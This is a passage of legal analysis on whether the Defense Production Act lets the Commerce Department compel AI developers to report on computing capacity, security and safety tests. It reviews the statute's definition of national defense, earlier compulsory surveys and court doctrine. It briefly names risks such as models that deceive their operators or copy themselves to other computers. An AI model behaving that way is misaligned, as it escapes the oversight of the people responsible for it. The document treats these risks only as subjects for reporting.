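A developer's best argument is that the definition of a domestic source seems to assume a contract with the government, so a company that has never signed one is outside the domestic industrial base. But that reading would exclude most companies that one would "reasonably" expect to supply the military later, and Congress expressly included them. Section 705 also uses a different phrase from "domestic industrial base", and the House Committee on Financial Services described the studies as covering the "commercial industrial base". A court would probably give section 705's phrase its ordinary meaning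 and include the main AI developers.

BIS's citation of the competitiveness finding is most useful on this point because Congress linked defense capacity to research and development for civilian as well as military production. The finding doesn't authorize anyone to demand a report, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that its consumer products place it outside the industrial base.

Cloud operators are an easier case because they already rent computing power to other businesses and could rent it to defense contractors. A trading firm that owned a huge cluster solely to predict market prices would have a better objection, because it would not be offering computing to anyone. But the 2003 sentence limits what officials may study, while they may question "any person". A study of how much computing power the country could mobilize in a war might reasonably include the firm's cluster.

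### How far courts would defer

The phrase "in his discretion" makes it harder to challenge the President's judgment about which information is needed. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute commits to the President's discretion. The government could cite that case if a company argued that a particular question was unnecessary.

The discretion covers what is necessary or appropriate, but the purpose must still be to enforce or administer the DPA. If a President demanded company records to help write Paul's imagined national curriculum, a court could find the demand unrelated to the DPA without second-guessing how useful the records were. The questions would also come from BIS, and courts review agencies' decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not treat the President as an agency. The government would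 argue that BIS was exercising the President's discretion, but it is unsettled how much of the President's protection from review extends to an official who does so.

BIS's interpretation of the statute would receive less deference than it once might have. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided less than three months before BIS published its proposal, the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A court would therefore decide for itself whether permanent quarterly reporting can be a "study" and whether AI developers belong to the industrial base. It could still give weight to an agency's reading, especially one that dates from the time of the statute and has stayed consistent. That helps BIS defend industry studies in general, because Commerce was already conducting them under section 705 when Congress approved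 them in 2003. It helps much less with a theory about AI safety reports that first appeared in 2023 and 2024. The Court also recognized that Congress can give officials discretion, and it mentioned "appropriate" as a word that leaves them flexibility. BIS would therefore have real latitude in choosing questions for a valid study, but not in deciding how far the statute extends.

### Can an information power serve safety oversight?

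A company could also object that BIS wanted to oversee AI safety, which is not the DPA's purpose. Nothing in Title I or Title III lets the government license AI models, set general safety standards for them or block a release. If the government could respond to a worrying report only by using a power the Act doesn't contain, collecting the report does not help to administer the Act. BIS's interest in developers' safeguards against theft and misuse is vulnerable to this objection. The government could pay for better safeguards under Title III, if it made the required findings, or require them in its own contracts, but it could not use the DPA to order every developer to install them.

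The government replies that safety and supply often overlap. A munitions battery that catches fire endangers soldiers and is also a reason to find another supplier. Similarly, the Pentagon can't sensibly rely on a model without knowing how often it fails or whether an enemy could manipulate it. Section 705 requires information to be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, but that information may also serve other purposes.

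That reply is right but incomplete, because the defense purpose has to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Department's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census. The census statute gave the Secretary of Commerce broad discretion over what to ask, but the Court sent the decision back to the department because the official reason for the question appeared contrived. A company challenging the AI reports would probably cite that case alongside BIS's public announcement, which emphasized safety standards and barely resembled an industrial-base study. BIS would point to the more detailed defense rationale in the Federal Register. That rationale is believable for questions about computing capacity, reliability and security, but less so for test results that officials could use only to judge whether a product was safe for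 the public.

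## How "national defense" came to cover more than the military

Officials can use section 705 only to help run the DPA, and most of the Act's powers depend on the term "national defense". A priority order under Title I has to promote it, a Title III loan or purchase has to be essential to it, and an industry study has to assess whether industry can support it. If the term meant only the armed forces, BIS would have struggled to justify questions about dangers to civilians. But Congress widened the definition repeatedly between 1953 and 2009, and Presidents have used the Act to obtain ventilators, baby formula and natural gas.

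### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 702(14), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4552*, defines "national defense" in two sentences. The first covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to other countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The second adds critical infrastructure protection and restoration, and emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law.

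Nothing in the text limits the energy programs to fuel for the military, or the space programs to military satellites. The other civilian terms have definitions of their own:

- **Critical infrastructure** means physical or cyber-based systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact on national security". National security here includes economic security and public health or safety.
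- **Homeland security** includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States, reduce vulnerability to terrorism, limit the damage from an attack and recover from it. The word "includes" leaves some room for other efforts, but all four examples concern terrorism.
- **Emergency preparedness** means preparing for a hazard or minimizing its effects on civilians. Under the Stafford Act, a hazard can come from "an accidental or man-caused event" as well as from a natural disaster.

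"Any directly related activity" covers only activities that relate directly to one of the listed programs, though the phrase sounds broader. If it covered anything that makes the country safer, Congress would hardly have needed to add homeland security later.

The word "programs" also matters, because it suggests that the government must be running one. Under Executive Order 13603, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4553*, Commerce can generally use its Title I powers only for programs that a designated secretary has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military production and space, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for everything else. If BIS said that it needed AI reports to plan priority orders protecting the power grid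 from hackers, a company's lawyer would ask to see Homeland Security's written determination.

The same order directs Commerce to assess whether industry can support national defense, and it does not require a written determination about a program for each industry study.

### Six changes between 1953 and 2009

Congress originally defined national defense by the agencies involved. The 1950 text, which Neenan and Nicastro quote, covered the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". This definition was partly circular, but it focused on the military. In 1953 Congress replaced it with a list of programs, which it has been expanding since.

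| Year | Law | Change to the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Public Law 83-95 | Lists programs instead of agencies; adds construction, military assistance to other countries and stockpiling |
| 1970 | Public Law 91-379 | Adds space |
| 1992 | Public Law 102-558 | Restates the definition, with "energy" in place of "atomic energy" |
| 1994 | Public Law 103-337 | Adds emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act |
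| 2003 | Public Law 108-195 | Adds critical infrastructure protection and restoration |
| 2009 | Public Law 111-67 | Adds homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to other countries |

In 1992 Congress changed "atomic energy" to "energy" in the definition of "national defense," which brought in oil, gas, coal and renewable power. The change is easy to miss because Congress rewrote the whole set of definitions at once. The Title 10 provision that resembles section 705 still has the older "atomic energy" wording.

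The 1994 addition came from civil defense. Congress had passed a civil defense law in 1950, mainly to prepare for a Soviet attack. In 1994 it repealed that law, moved civil defense into the Stafford Act and extended it to all hazards. Preparing civilians for a nuclear strike had always been close to national defense, but after 1994 the term also covered preparing them for a hurricane or a chemical accident.

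### What the government compelled during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of this wider definition. On March 18, 2020, Trump issued Executive Order 13909, which gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services the Title I powers over health and medical resources needed to respond to the virus. An order on March 23 dealt with hoarding. On March 27, Executive Order 13911 gave the health and homeland security secretaries further powers, including some under Title VII.

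Title VII contains section 705, so both departments could in principle demand information for the pandemic response. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4555* lists these delegations in a note under section 705. But the Code's editors put similar notes under other sections of Title VII, so the note is poor evidence that anyone in the White House was thinking about surveys.

The best-known orders concerned goods. On March 27, Trump directed the health secretary to require General Motors (GM) to accept and prioritize ventilator contracts, and on April 8 the department announced a $489.4 million contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators. On April 2, he told the homeland security secretary to use the Act to acquire N95 respirators from 3M. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then used the power to allocate scarce materials to restrict exports of masks and gloves. Relying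 on a Government Accountability Office report, Neenan and Nicastro count at least 73 uses of Title I for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021, a period that covers both the Trump and Biden administrations.

Executive Order 13909 did not specify which phrase in section 702 made medical supplies a matter of national defense. Emergency preparedness is the best candidate. The Stafford Act's definition of a natural disaster lists storms, earthquakes, fires and similar events, then adds any "other catastrophe" that may cause substantial injury to people. A pandemic fits those words, although a company could have argued that "other catastrophe" covers only physical events like the others listed. Critical infrastructure protection is a reasonable second basis, since hospitals are vital systems and a shortage of equipment can disable them.

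Trump was more explicit about meat. Outbreaks among workers had closed several large slaughterhouses, and on April 28 he signed Executive Order 13917, which gave the Secretary of Agriculture Title I powers over meat and poultry. The order describes the closures as undermining critical infrastructure. It therefore relied mainly on the 2003 addition, even though people could have replaced meat with other foods, with some inconvenience.

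### What the courts said about the meat order

In the main cases, the families of infected workers sued the meat company Tyson Foods in state courts. Tyson moved the cases to federal court under a statute that protects people acting under a federal officer's direction. It argued that the government had wanted its plants to stay open, citing the DPA order and the designation of food as critical infrastructure.

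Two appeals courts rejected this. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the Eighth Circuit found that Tyson had not been acting under federal direction when the workers fell ill. Much of the relevant conduct came before April 28, and officials calling an industry critical does not make it an arm of the government. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), concluding that officials had strongly encouraged Tyson to keep operating but had not ordered it to.

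A federal judge in Missouri gave the order more weight in a case workers brought against Smithfield Foods. The judge dismissed the suit in May 2020, partly because the order had put federal agencies in charge of how the plants should operate safely.

None of these decisions settled whether meat is part of national defense. The appeals courts did not need to decide this, because the government had not compelled Tyson to do anything at the relevant time. The manufacturers that did receive compulsory orders had little reason to sue, since they were being paid and few would have wanted to argue in April 2020 that they shouldn't have to make ventilators.

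### Baby formula, clean energy and gas

Later uses had less to do with the military. In May 2022, after a recall and a factory closure caused a shortage of infant formula, Biden used Title I to give formula makers priority for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup. The following month he invoked Title III to expand production of solar parts, transformers, heat pumps, insulation and hydrogen equipment. The Act gives some support for this, because its definition of national defense includes energy and one of its findings supports greater reliance on renewable sources. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) discusses this point. In March 2025 Trump invoked Titles III and VII to increase mineral production. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon also used Title III to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare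 earths company. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas capacity was critical infrastructure needed for national defense, citing military operations and allies' energy security. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has since put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants.

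### Three ways to bring AI within the definition

The definition doesn't mention AI, but that isn't a serious problem for the government, because the definition doesn't mention ventilators or heat pumps either. Of the purposes it lists, AI reports would most plausibly serve military production, critical infrastructure and homeland security.

The factual case for military use of AI was already decent in 2023 and is now much stronger. Grantham-Philips covered one sign of this, the Pentagon's February ultimatum to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, concerns the department's later decision to exclude Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its supply chain. The exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax contractual limits on how Claude could be used. Officials would have little reason to exclude Claude unless the military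 or its contractors would otherwise use it.

Members of Congress from both parties also treat frontier AI as a military concern. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The bill is only a proposal, and BIS's 2024 rule would have applied to developers with no defense contract.

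Military production has been in the definition since 1953, and AI that the armed forces buy easily fits it. A supplier's capacity, reliability and security are all directly related to whether it can deliver. Questions about dangers to the public have a weaker connection to military production. BIS wanted to prepare for enemies who develop weapons with AI, which is a military purpose, but it takes several steps to connect that purpose to one company's test results, and the words "directly related" do not allow many.

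**Critical infrastructure.** One version of this argument is that AI is itself critical infrastructure. That may become true of data centers and widely used models as banks, hospitals and utilities come to depend on them. The argument is weak for a model still in training, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet and losing it would mostly hurt the developer. The 2023 order was largely about models still in training.

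The stronger version of the argument is that AI threatens existing infrastructure. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help someone shut down a water system, and a utility would benefit from a warning before the model's release. Congress expressly included cyber-based systems in 2003, so this purpose fits the statute well. But the argument is hard to limit, because trucks, drones and fertilizer can also damage infrastructure, and it would be odd if the DPA allowed permanent reporting on the safety of every product that can.

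This argument is also weaker for biological weapons than it first appears. The definition mentions public health only as something harmed when a vital system fails, whereas an engineered virus harms people directly. The government would have to argue that a severe epidemic also disables hospitals, ports and power plants by keeping their workers at home. That is plausible after COVID-19, but the connection is less direct.

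**Homeland security.** Terrorism is the closer fit for biological weapons. Biden's interim instructions called for test results on biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, which is very close to preventing terrorist attacks. A model that deceives its operators or copies itself to other computers, though, doesn't involve terrorists unless they are using it. Emergency preparedness would fit those risks better, because a hazard can come from an accident. But the definition includes only preparedness activities "conducted pursuant to" the Stafford Act, and FEMA runs those. Commerce would have to explain how its reports served FEMA's work.

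Military use is the strongest basis overall. It has the oldest text and the most evidence behind it, and it leads to questions about supply, which the DPA's powers are meant to address. Critical infrastructure adds support where the concern is cyberattacks, and homeland security does so for biological terrorism, but neither could support all the reports.

BIS made this harder for itself in 2024 by leaving out the definition's second sentence, even though Biden's order had listed protecting critical infrastructure among its aims. A future rule should quote both sentences and match its questions to particular phrases in them.

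### Accepted practice or unchecked drift?

Supporters of a broad reading can point to how Presidents of both parties have used the Act and how Congress has responded. In the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, Congress provided $10 billion for using the DPA against the pandemic, and members who voted for that money knew how Presidents had been using the Act. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020. The Supreme Court also held in *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978) that when Congress re-enacts a statute without changing it, courts presume that Congress knew of the established official interpretation and adopted it.

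*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the same history as a loss of limits. It argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of "national defense" to subsidize industries they favor. Some members of Congress have also objected to particular uses, including Biden's support for clean energy.

The timing of the renewals weakens the re-enactment argument. Congress last passed a long renewal in 2018, before the pandemic, the formula shortage and the AI order, and the extensions since then have been short. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court declined to infer approval of an interpretation from isolated amendments that didn't address it. An extension that changes "September 30" to "December 11" is that kind of amendment. The pandemic funding is better evidence, but it shows that Congress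 approved of using the Act for medical supplies, not for every later purpose.

Until this year, the government had little court approval to cite either. A dispute then arose over Sable Offshore, which owns a California oil pipeline closed since a 2015 spill. On March 13, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable to restart the pipeline under the DPA. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) justified the order partly by saying that California's policies had left U.S. forces dependent on foreign oil. Ten days earlier, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) had advised that such an order can override state law.

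A state court in Santa Barbara ruled on April 17 that the order did not cancel its injunction against running the pipeline, according to the Governor of California (2026). But on August 19 a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, allowed the pipeline to keep operating (Oil & Gas Journal, *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*). Wilson described the DPA as giving the President "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry" (quoted in Bud's Offshore Energy).

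A lawyer defending AI reports would quote that line, but the case gives little guidance on how far "national defense" extends, because the definition expressly includes energy production. Section 101(c) also gives the President a separate power to maximize domestic energy supplies. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority* (2026), the pipeline order also relied on a domestic energy emergency that Trump had declared earlier. Wilson is also a trial judge, whose rulings do not bind other courts. In Law360's *Feds Gain Ground in Energy Permit Turf War with States*, legal experts said they could not recall a federal appeals court deciding whether the DPA overrides state law on energy projects.

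Congress itself made the largest expansions of "national defense" by statute, so the criticism that the term's meaning has drifted is only half right. A court should take the statutory words seriously even when the result is surprising. No appeals court appears to have approved the loosest applications, such as to meat or infant formula, but the text does not plainly rule them out.

In nearly every example, the government wanted more of something: masks, vaccines, formula, transformers or gas. The history therefore doesn't show that the Act covers activities unrelated to supply. Congress widened the reasons the country might need goods and services, but the powers in Titles I and III remained powers to obtain them. An AI company can therefore accept the whole definition of national defense, rather than argue that it covers only the military, and ask what the government would buy, build or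 redirect after reading the company's test results.

### Does adding public health concede a gap?

H.R. 7688, the pending bill to renew the DPA, would add two phrases to the definition of "national defense." One covers emergency preparedness under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency. The other covers "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" more generally.

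The government could argue that the bill only confirms what the Act already covers. Presidents of both parties used the Act against COVID-19, Congress funded that use, and the bill would write it into the statute to avoid disputes over whether a virus is a "catastrophe". Congress has amended the DPA this way before. It added the sentence on industry studies in 2003 to clarify an existing practice.

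The opposite reading relies on the Supreme Court's presumption in *Stone v. INS* (1995) that Congress intends an amendment to have a real effect. If the old definition already covered pandemics, the new words would add nothing. The Congressional Research Service says the change would expand the definition, and a company's lawyer would say the same. The lawyer could add that if Congress needed new words to cover a pandemic that killed over a million Americans, it would surely need them to cover AI. The bill mentions AI as a subject for a committee to study but does not add it to the definition.

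Confirmation is the more natural reading for medical supplies, because the Stafford Act's wording already covers a pandemic reasonably well. For AI, the gap argument has some force against reports that depend on a loose reading of "directly related activity", but almost none against reports based on military production, which has been in the definition for more than seventy years.

If Congress passed the bill, the government could more easily justify requiring one kind of AI report, the results of tests on whether a model helps people make dangerous pathogens. Preparing for a public health emergency plausibly includes preparing for an engineered pandemic, whether or not a terrorist caused it, so officials would no longer need to rely on terrorism or damage to infrastructure as the justification. They would still have to connect the results to a decision under the DPA, such as whether to buy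 vaccines.

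## Earlier compulsory surveys of industry in peacetime

Most of the DPA's history concerns goods, but the government has also used section 705 for decades just to ask companies questions, usually without an emergency. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the AI reports in September 2024, Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez said in the announcement that the reports would build on the bureau's "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". That history makes a one-time survey of AI developers look fairly ordinary, but it gives much less support to a permanent duty to report every quarter.

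### How the survey program works

*National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to the White House budget office, describes how the bureau surveys industry and cites section 705 as the program's authority. A survey usually starts with a request from another agency, such as the Pentagon or NASA, that wants to know whether an industry can keep supplying it but lacks BIS's power to make companies answer. BIS tests a draft questionnaire on experts and companies, sends out the final version, and typically delivers a report 12 to 18 months after the request.

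The usual questions cover employment, finances, suppliers, production, research, investment and export controls. BIS normally asks for three years of past data and an estimate for the year ahead, and expects the average company to need about 11 hours to respond. It estimates that its surveys reach about 28,000 companies a year. In calculating the cost, it assumes that only three-quarters of them will reply, even though the law requires them to.

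The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on two recent chip surveys that it has conducted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects from rocket propulsion to healthcare products. A Department of Commerce (2002) notice, published the year before Congress added the sentence on industry studies, describes essentially the same work. The program has covered AI before, and *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) dates the last published assessment of the American AI industry to 1994.

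The surveys have drawn little public comment. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote formal rules for them, it received two comments and reprinted both in *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). The 2025 renewal drew one comment, which BIS considered off topic.

### Foreign equipment in communications networks, 2011

One survey, in 2011, did cause a fight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) questioned telecommunications companies about the equipment in their networks, at the request of a Pentagon office that worried about relying on a global market for network technology. The bureau's *National Security Assessment*, which contains the plan for the survey, cites section 705 and Reagan's 1988 order on emergency preparedness. BIS planned to send the survey once, to about 900 companies, and estimated that each response would take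 14 hours.

On the first page of its questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that the law required an answer, and that failure to respond could bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. BIS asked which brands of equipment and how many units a company had installed at a facility, and whether anyone could update the software from outside the United States. For each year from 2007 to 2010, a company had to report how many times it had found unauthorized hardware connected to the facility. It also had to report how often it had found hidden functions that could copy, alter or redirect data. Other questions covered counterfeit parts and how often the company scanned for malicious software.

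Bloomberg's *Obama Invokes Cold-War Security Powers to Unmask Chinese Telecom Spyware* reported that officials were looking for Chinese spying tools and that AT&T and Verizon were among the companies that received the survey. Several companies hesitated to cooperate. According to a former official, they had learned that Chinese hackers broke into the Commerce unit in charge of the survey in 2006, and Commerce had refused their request for specific protections for the data. Two trade groups complained on June 8 that the government had not explained how it would use and share the answers. They also objected to the use of the DPA, which they saw as a break with a tradition of voluntary cooperation on security. BIS extended its June 10 deadline but went ahead with the survey.

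Eighty-nine network operators supplied information, according to a summary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later published. Bloomberg reported that the survey went to "dozens" of companies, so BIS may have sent it to fewer than the 900 it had planned. The low count therefore doesn't show that 800 companies refused to comply. Only authorized officials may read the full report.

The government's best precedent for AI is a survey in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compelled private companies to describe their security practices and past security failures on networks that mostly carried civilian traffic. American troops were fighting in Afghanistan at the time, but the survey had nothing to do with that war. BIS later conducted a similar compulsory survey, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* on security software in communications systems, at the request of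 the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

The connection to defense was also much easier to explain than it is for some of the AI questions. BIS was asking about the safety of networks the Pentagon used, where a hidden device could expose military communications. Those AI questions are about whether a company's own products might help a customer hurt somebody else.

### The chip shortage of 2021

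In 2021 a semiconductor shortage stopped production at American car plants. The Commerce Department wanted to know where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them, but many companies refused to hand over their data. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), which invited chipmakers and their customers, foreign and domestic, to respond by November 8. BIS asked chipmakers for the products with the largest backlogs, the top three customers for each, inventories in days, and any plans to add capacity. It based the request on Biden's executive order on supply chains and cited no DPA power.

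Answering was voluntary, but *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told industry representatives she might use the DPA if they didn't respond. It was not clear exactly how she would have used it. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, supported the effort but wanted to know how Commerce would protect and use the data (Northam, 2021).

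The threat partly worked. The Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. But some big Asian manufacturers left out sensitive customer data. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company gave no customer-specific information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*. Raimondo repeated the threat on the day of the deadline but does not appear to have carried it out.

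This episode is weak legal precedent. Commerce compelled nobody, so no company had a reason to ask a judge whether the DPA covered customer lists in a commercial shortage. The episode does show that a Commerce Secretary thought she could compel companies to answer, and that companies took the possibility seriously enough to answer at least in part.

### Older chips and drug ingredients

Commerce made its next chip survey, announced in December 2023, mandatory from the start. It covered mature-node chips, older designs still used in great numbers in cars, medical devices and weapons. Chinese producers were expanding quickly, and Commerce feared that a flood of cheap chips would undercut American factories.

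BIS required answers from important companies in sectors that support national security and critical infrastructure, if they made, assembled or distributed products containing microelectronics. It also required answers from companies that designed or supplied mature-node chips made in China. Companies had 30 days to respond, and BIS expected the work to take 12 to 16 hours. It accepted estimates and didn't expect companies to collect missing data from their suppliers, which may help explain why the survey seems to have met no organized resistance. BIS described the survey as a one-time collection but warned that it might run similar ones later.

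The obvious response to a surge in cheap imports is a tariff, which the DPA doesn't provide for. Title III could subsidize American factories, so the survey had some connection to the Act. But BIS describes its surveys as informing "U.S. Government policies and proposals" in general. The government could cite this as evidence that section 705 surveys have long supported more than the use of the DPA's own powers. A skeptical judge might reply that BIS has always read "administration of" the Act too loosely.

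Alongside this survey, BIS ran a broader one of microelectronics that Congress had ordered. Section 9904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 required Commerce to assess whether the industry could support national defense, using a mandatory survey under section 705. Congress therefore knew about the survey power and chose it for a commercial technology in peacetime, which is better evidence of its approval than silence would be. A company could object that Congress has given no such instruction for AI, but BIS has run dozens of surveys without one.

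The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used section 705 for a survey on active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances in a drug that produce its effect. BIS told recipients that they had to respond, but that it understood any forecasts to be speculative and would use them only for aggregate statistics. The 2025 filing lists this survey among five recent ones, along with a survey on influenza vaccines, the two chip surveys and a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment". BIS was therefore still counting an AI survey as part of its normal program months after Trump revoked Biden's order.

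### How the AI reports compare

Like the earlier surveys, the AI survey of January 2024 was sent once to companies BIS had picked, but its questions were less familiar. Comments by the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, suggest that BIS asked about pauses in development or deployment, the role of outside evaluators, scores on performance benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities (SIIA 2024). The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in September 2024 departed further from earlier practice.

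| | Telecom survey, 2011 | Chip request, 2021 (voluntary) | Mature-node survey, announced 2023 | AI reports, proposed 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off or recurring | Once | Once | Once | Every quarter |
| Present or future | Mostly past and present | Past and present, with expansion plans | Mostly present, with some forecasts | Present, and plans for the next six months |
| Supply or safety | Network security and supply | Supply | Supply | Supply, security and dangers to the public |
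| Companies | About 900 planned; 89 network operators answered | More than 150 responses | Companies in several industries | Zero to 15 |
| Trade secrets | Equipment, suppliers, security failures | Customers, inventories | Chip sources and uses | Training plans, protection of weights, test results |

The clearest difference is the schedule. BIS has surveyed the same industry again after some years, but none of these surveys created a standing duty to report. The Department of Commerce gave the program's frequency in 2025 as "on occasion". The AI reports would also have taken more work. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year for all the AI companies together, or about 333 hours each by SIIA's calculation if there are 15 companies. That is roughly 30 times the 11 hours of an average survey, and SIIA thought BIS's estimate was too low. SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year instead. An annual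 survey would have been much easier to defend as a continuation of what BIS already did.

Under a 1992 law amending the DPA, companies that sell weapons abroad must report to Commerce every year on offsets, which are side deals such as a promise to buy parts from the customer's country. Regular reporting to Commerce is therefore compatible with the Act, but Congress created this duty in a separate provision and didn't leave Commerce to derive it from section 705.

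BIS's AI proposal would also have required companies to determine for themselves whether they were above the thresholds and, if so, to report to BIS, which looks more like a regulatory filing than a survey. In an ordinary survey, BIS identifies the companies and writes to them. BIS told companies that had not received the chip surveys to get in touch if they thought they should take part, but it required answers only from companies it had notified.

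BIS routinely asks companies for forecasts, but it usually wants rough numbers that it can add to many others. A notice that a named company will start a huge training run in the spring would disclose a specific business plan. Combining the answers would also hide very little, because there are at most 15 companies and perhaps only two or three.

Neither the small number of companies nor the sensitivity of the information is a legal problem in itself. Section 705 covers "any person", and a chipmaker's list of main customers or a list of the weak points in a telephone network is also a valuable secret. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that the AI information was "extremely sensitive" and promised the same confidentiality as for its other surveys. It also proposed that companies send their quarterly notices by email, which SIIA considered unsafe for details about AI models. Industry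 had made much the same complaint about Commerce's security over the telecom survey thirteen years earlier.

None of the earlier surveys described here required a company to report how its own product might help someone attack the public. The telecom survey is still a good model for asking how a developer protects its weights or whether intruders have tampered with its training. BIS could even argue that red-team results resemble the hidden functions it asked about in 2011, since both concern unwanted behavior in a complex system. That argument covers a flaw that would make a model unreliable for the military, but not a test of whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon.

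### How much weight long practice carries

Courts give weight to long-standing executive practice. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a presidential order that withdrew public land from private oil claims, although no statute clearly allowed it. Presidents had already issued at least 252 similar orders. Congress had known about them and not objected, which the Court treated as a sign of consent.

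BIS has a stronger case for its ordinary surveys. Congress wrote industry studies into section 705 in 2003, then ordered a survey under it in the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act. Congress's many renewals of the DPA add less support, since a short extension is little evidence of its view of the surveys.

A company could answer that nobody has tested the practice in court. Baker notes a surprising lack of litigation over the DPA outside foreign takeovers, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s. Companies may have answered surveys because 11 hours of work costs less than a lawsuit. Baker also reports that President George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 renewal but warned that in peacetime section 705 "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. The surveys continued, however, and Congress endorsed them a decade later. A court would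 be unlikely to hold now that BIS can't survey an industry in peacetime.

How far that acceptance extends is harder to determine. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the government relied on a long record of Presidents settling legal claims with other countries. The Supreme Court refused to treat that record as support for a presidential order telling state courts to reconsider criminal cases, which was a different kind of act. An AI company would similarly argue that BIS's record supports its authority to conduct studies, but not to create a permanent filing system.

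*SEC v. Sloan* (1978) is closer on the facts. A statute let the Securities and Exchange Commission suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days, and the Commission had long renewed such orders back to back, in this case for more than a year. It argued that Congress knew of the practice and had accepted it. The Court ruled against the Commission because the statute didn't allow a short suspension to become an indefinite one. The comparison is imperfect because section 705, unlike that statute, sets no time limit.

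Companies would also cite *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that when an agency has not claimed a power for many years, its inaction may suggest that Congress never granted it. Past inaction proves little about red-team tests on AI, because the models in question barely existed before 2023. It is stronger evidence against using section 705 to monitor dangerous products in general. Toxic chemicals and explosives are much older than the DPA, and Commerce doesn't appear to have used section 705 to demand regular reports on the risks they pose to the public.

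BIS could therefore defend another one-time AI survey on capacity and security, and perhaps an annual one, largely by citing its past surveys. It would have to persuade a court that the text of section 705 authorizes a quarterly filing duty or a demand for test results about dangers to the public.

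## Is peacetime use for AI an overreach of emergency power?

Many critics of Executive Order 14110 argued that the DPA is an emergency law for getting things made, and that Biden used it in peacetime to start regulating AI when Congress had passed no law to do so. If they are right, even a one-time survey about the risks of AI would be suspect, not just quarterly reporting.

### The critics' case

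Critics began objecting within weeks. In December 2023, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She pointed out that Biden had used it on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production. A month later, Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, accused Biden of stretching a law meant to address wartime shortages into a regulatory scheme.

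Twenty state attorneys general argued in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Act lets the government encourage the production of AI but not regulate its development, Fox News reports. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes, who led the group, said the administration "cannot simply bypass congressional authority". Free-market groups also objected. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* calls the reports a "backdoor licensing regime", and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) filed a comment opposing BIS's proposed rule as an abuse of the Act. Grabow, at the Cato Institute, makes the related complaint that the Act has lost its limits.

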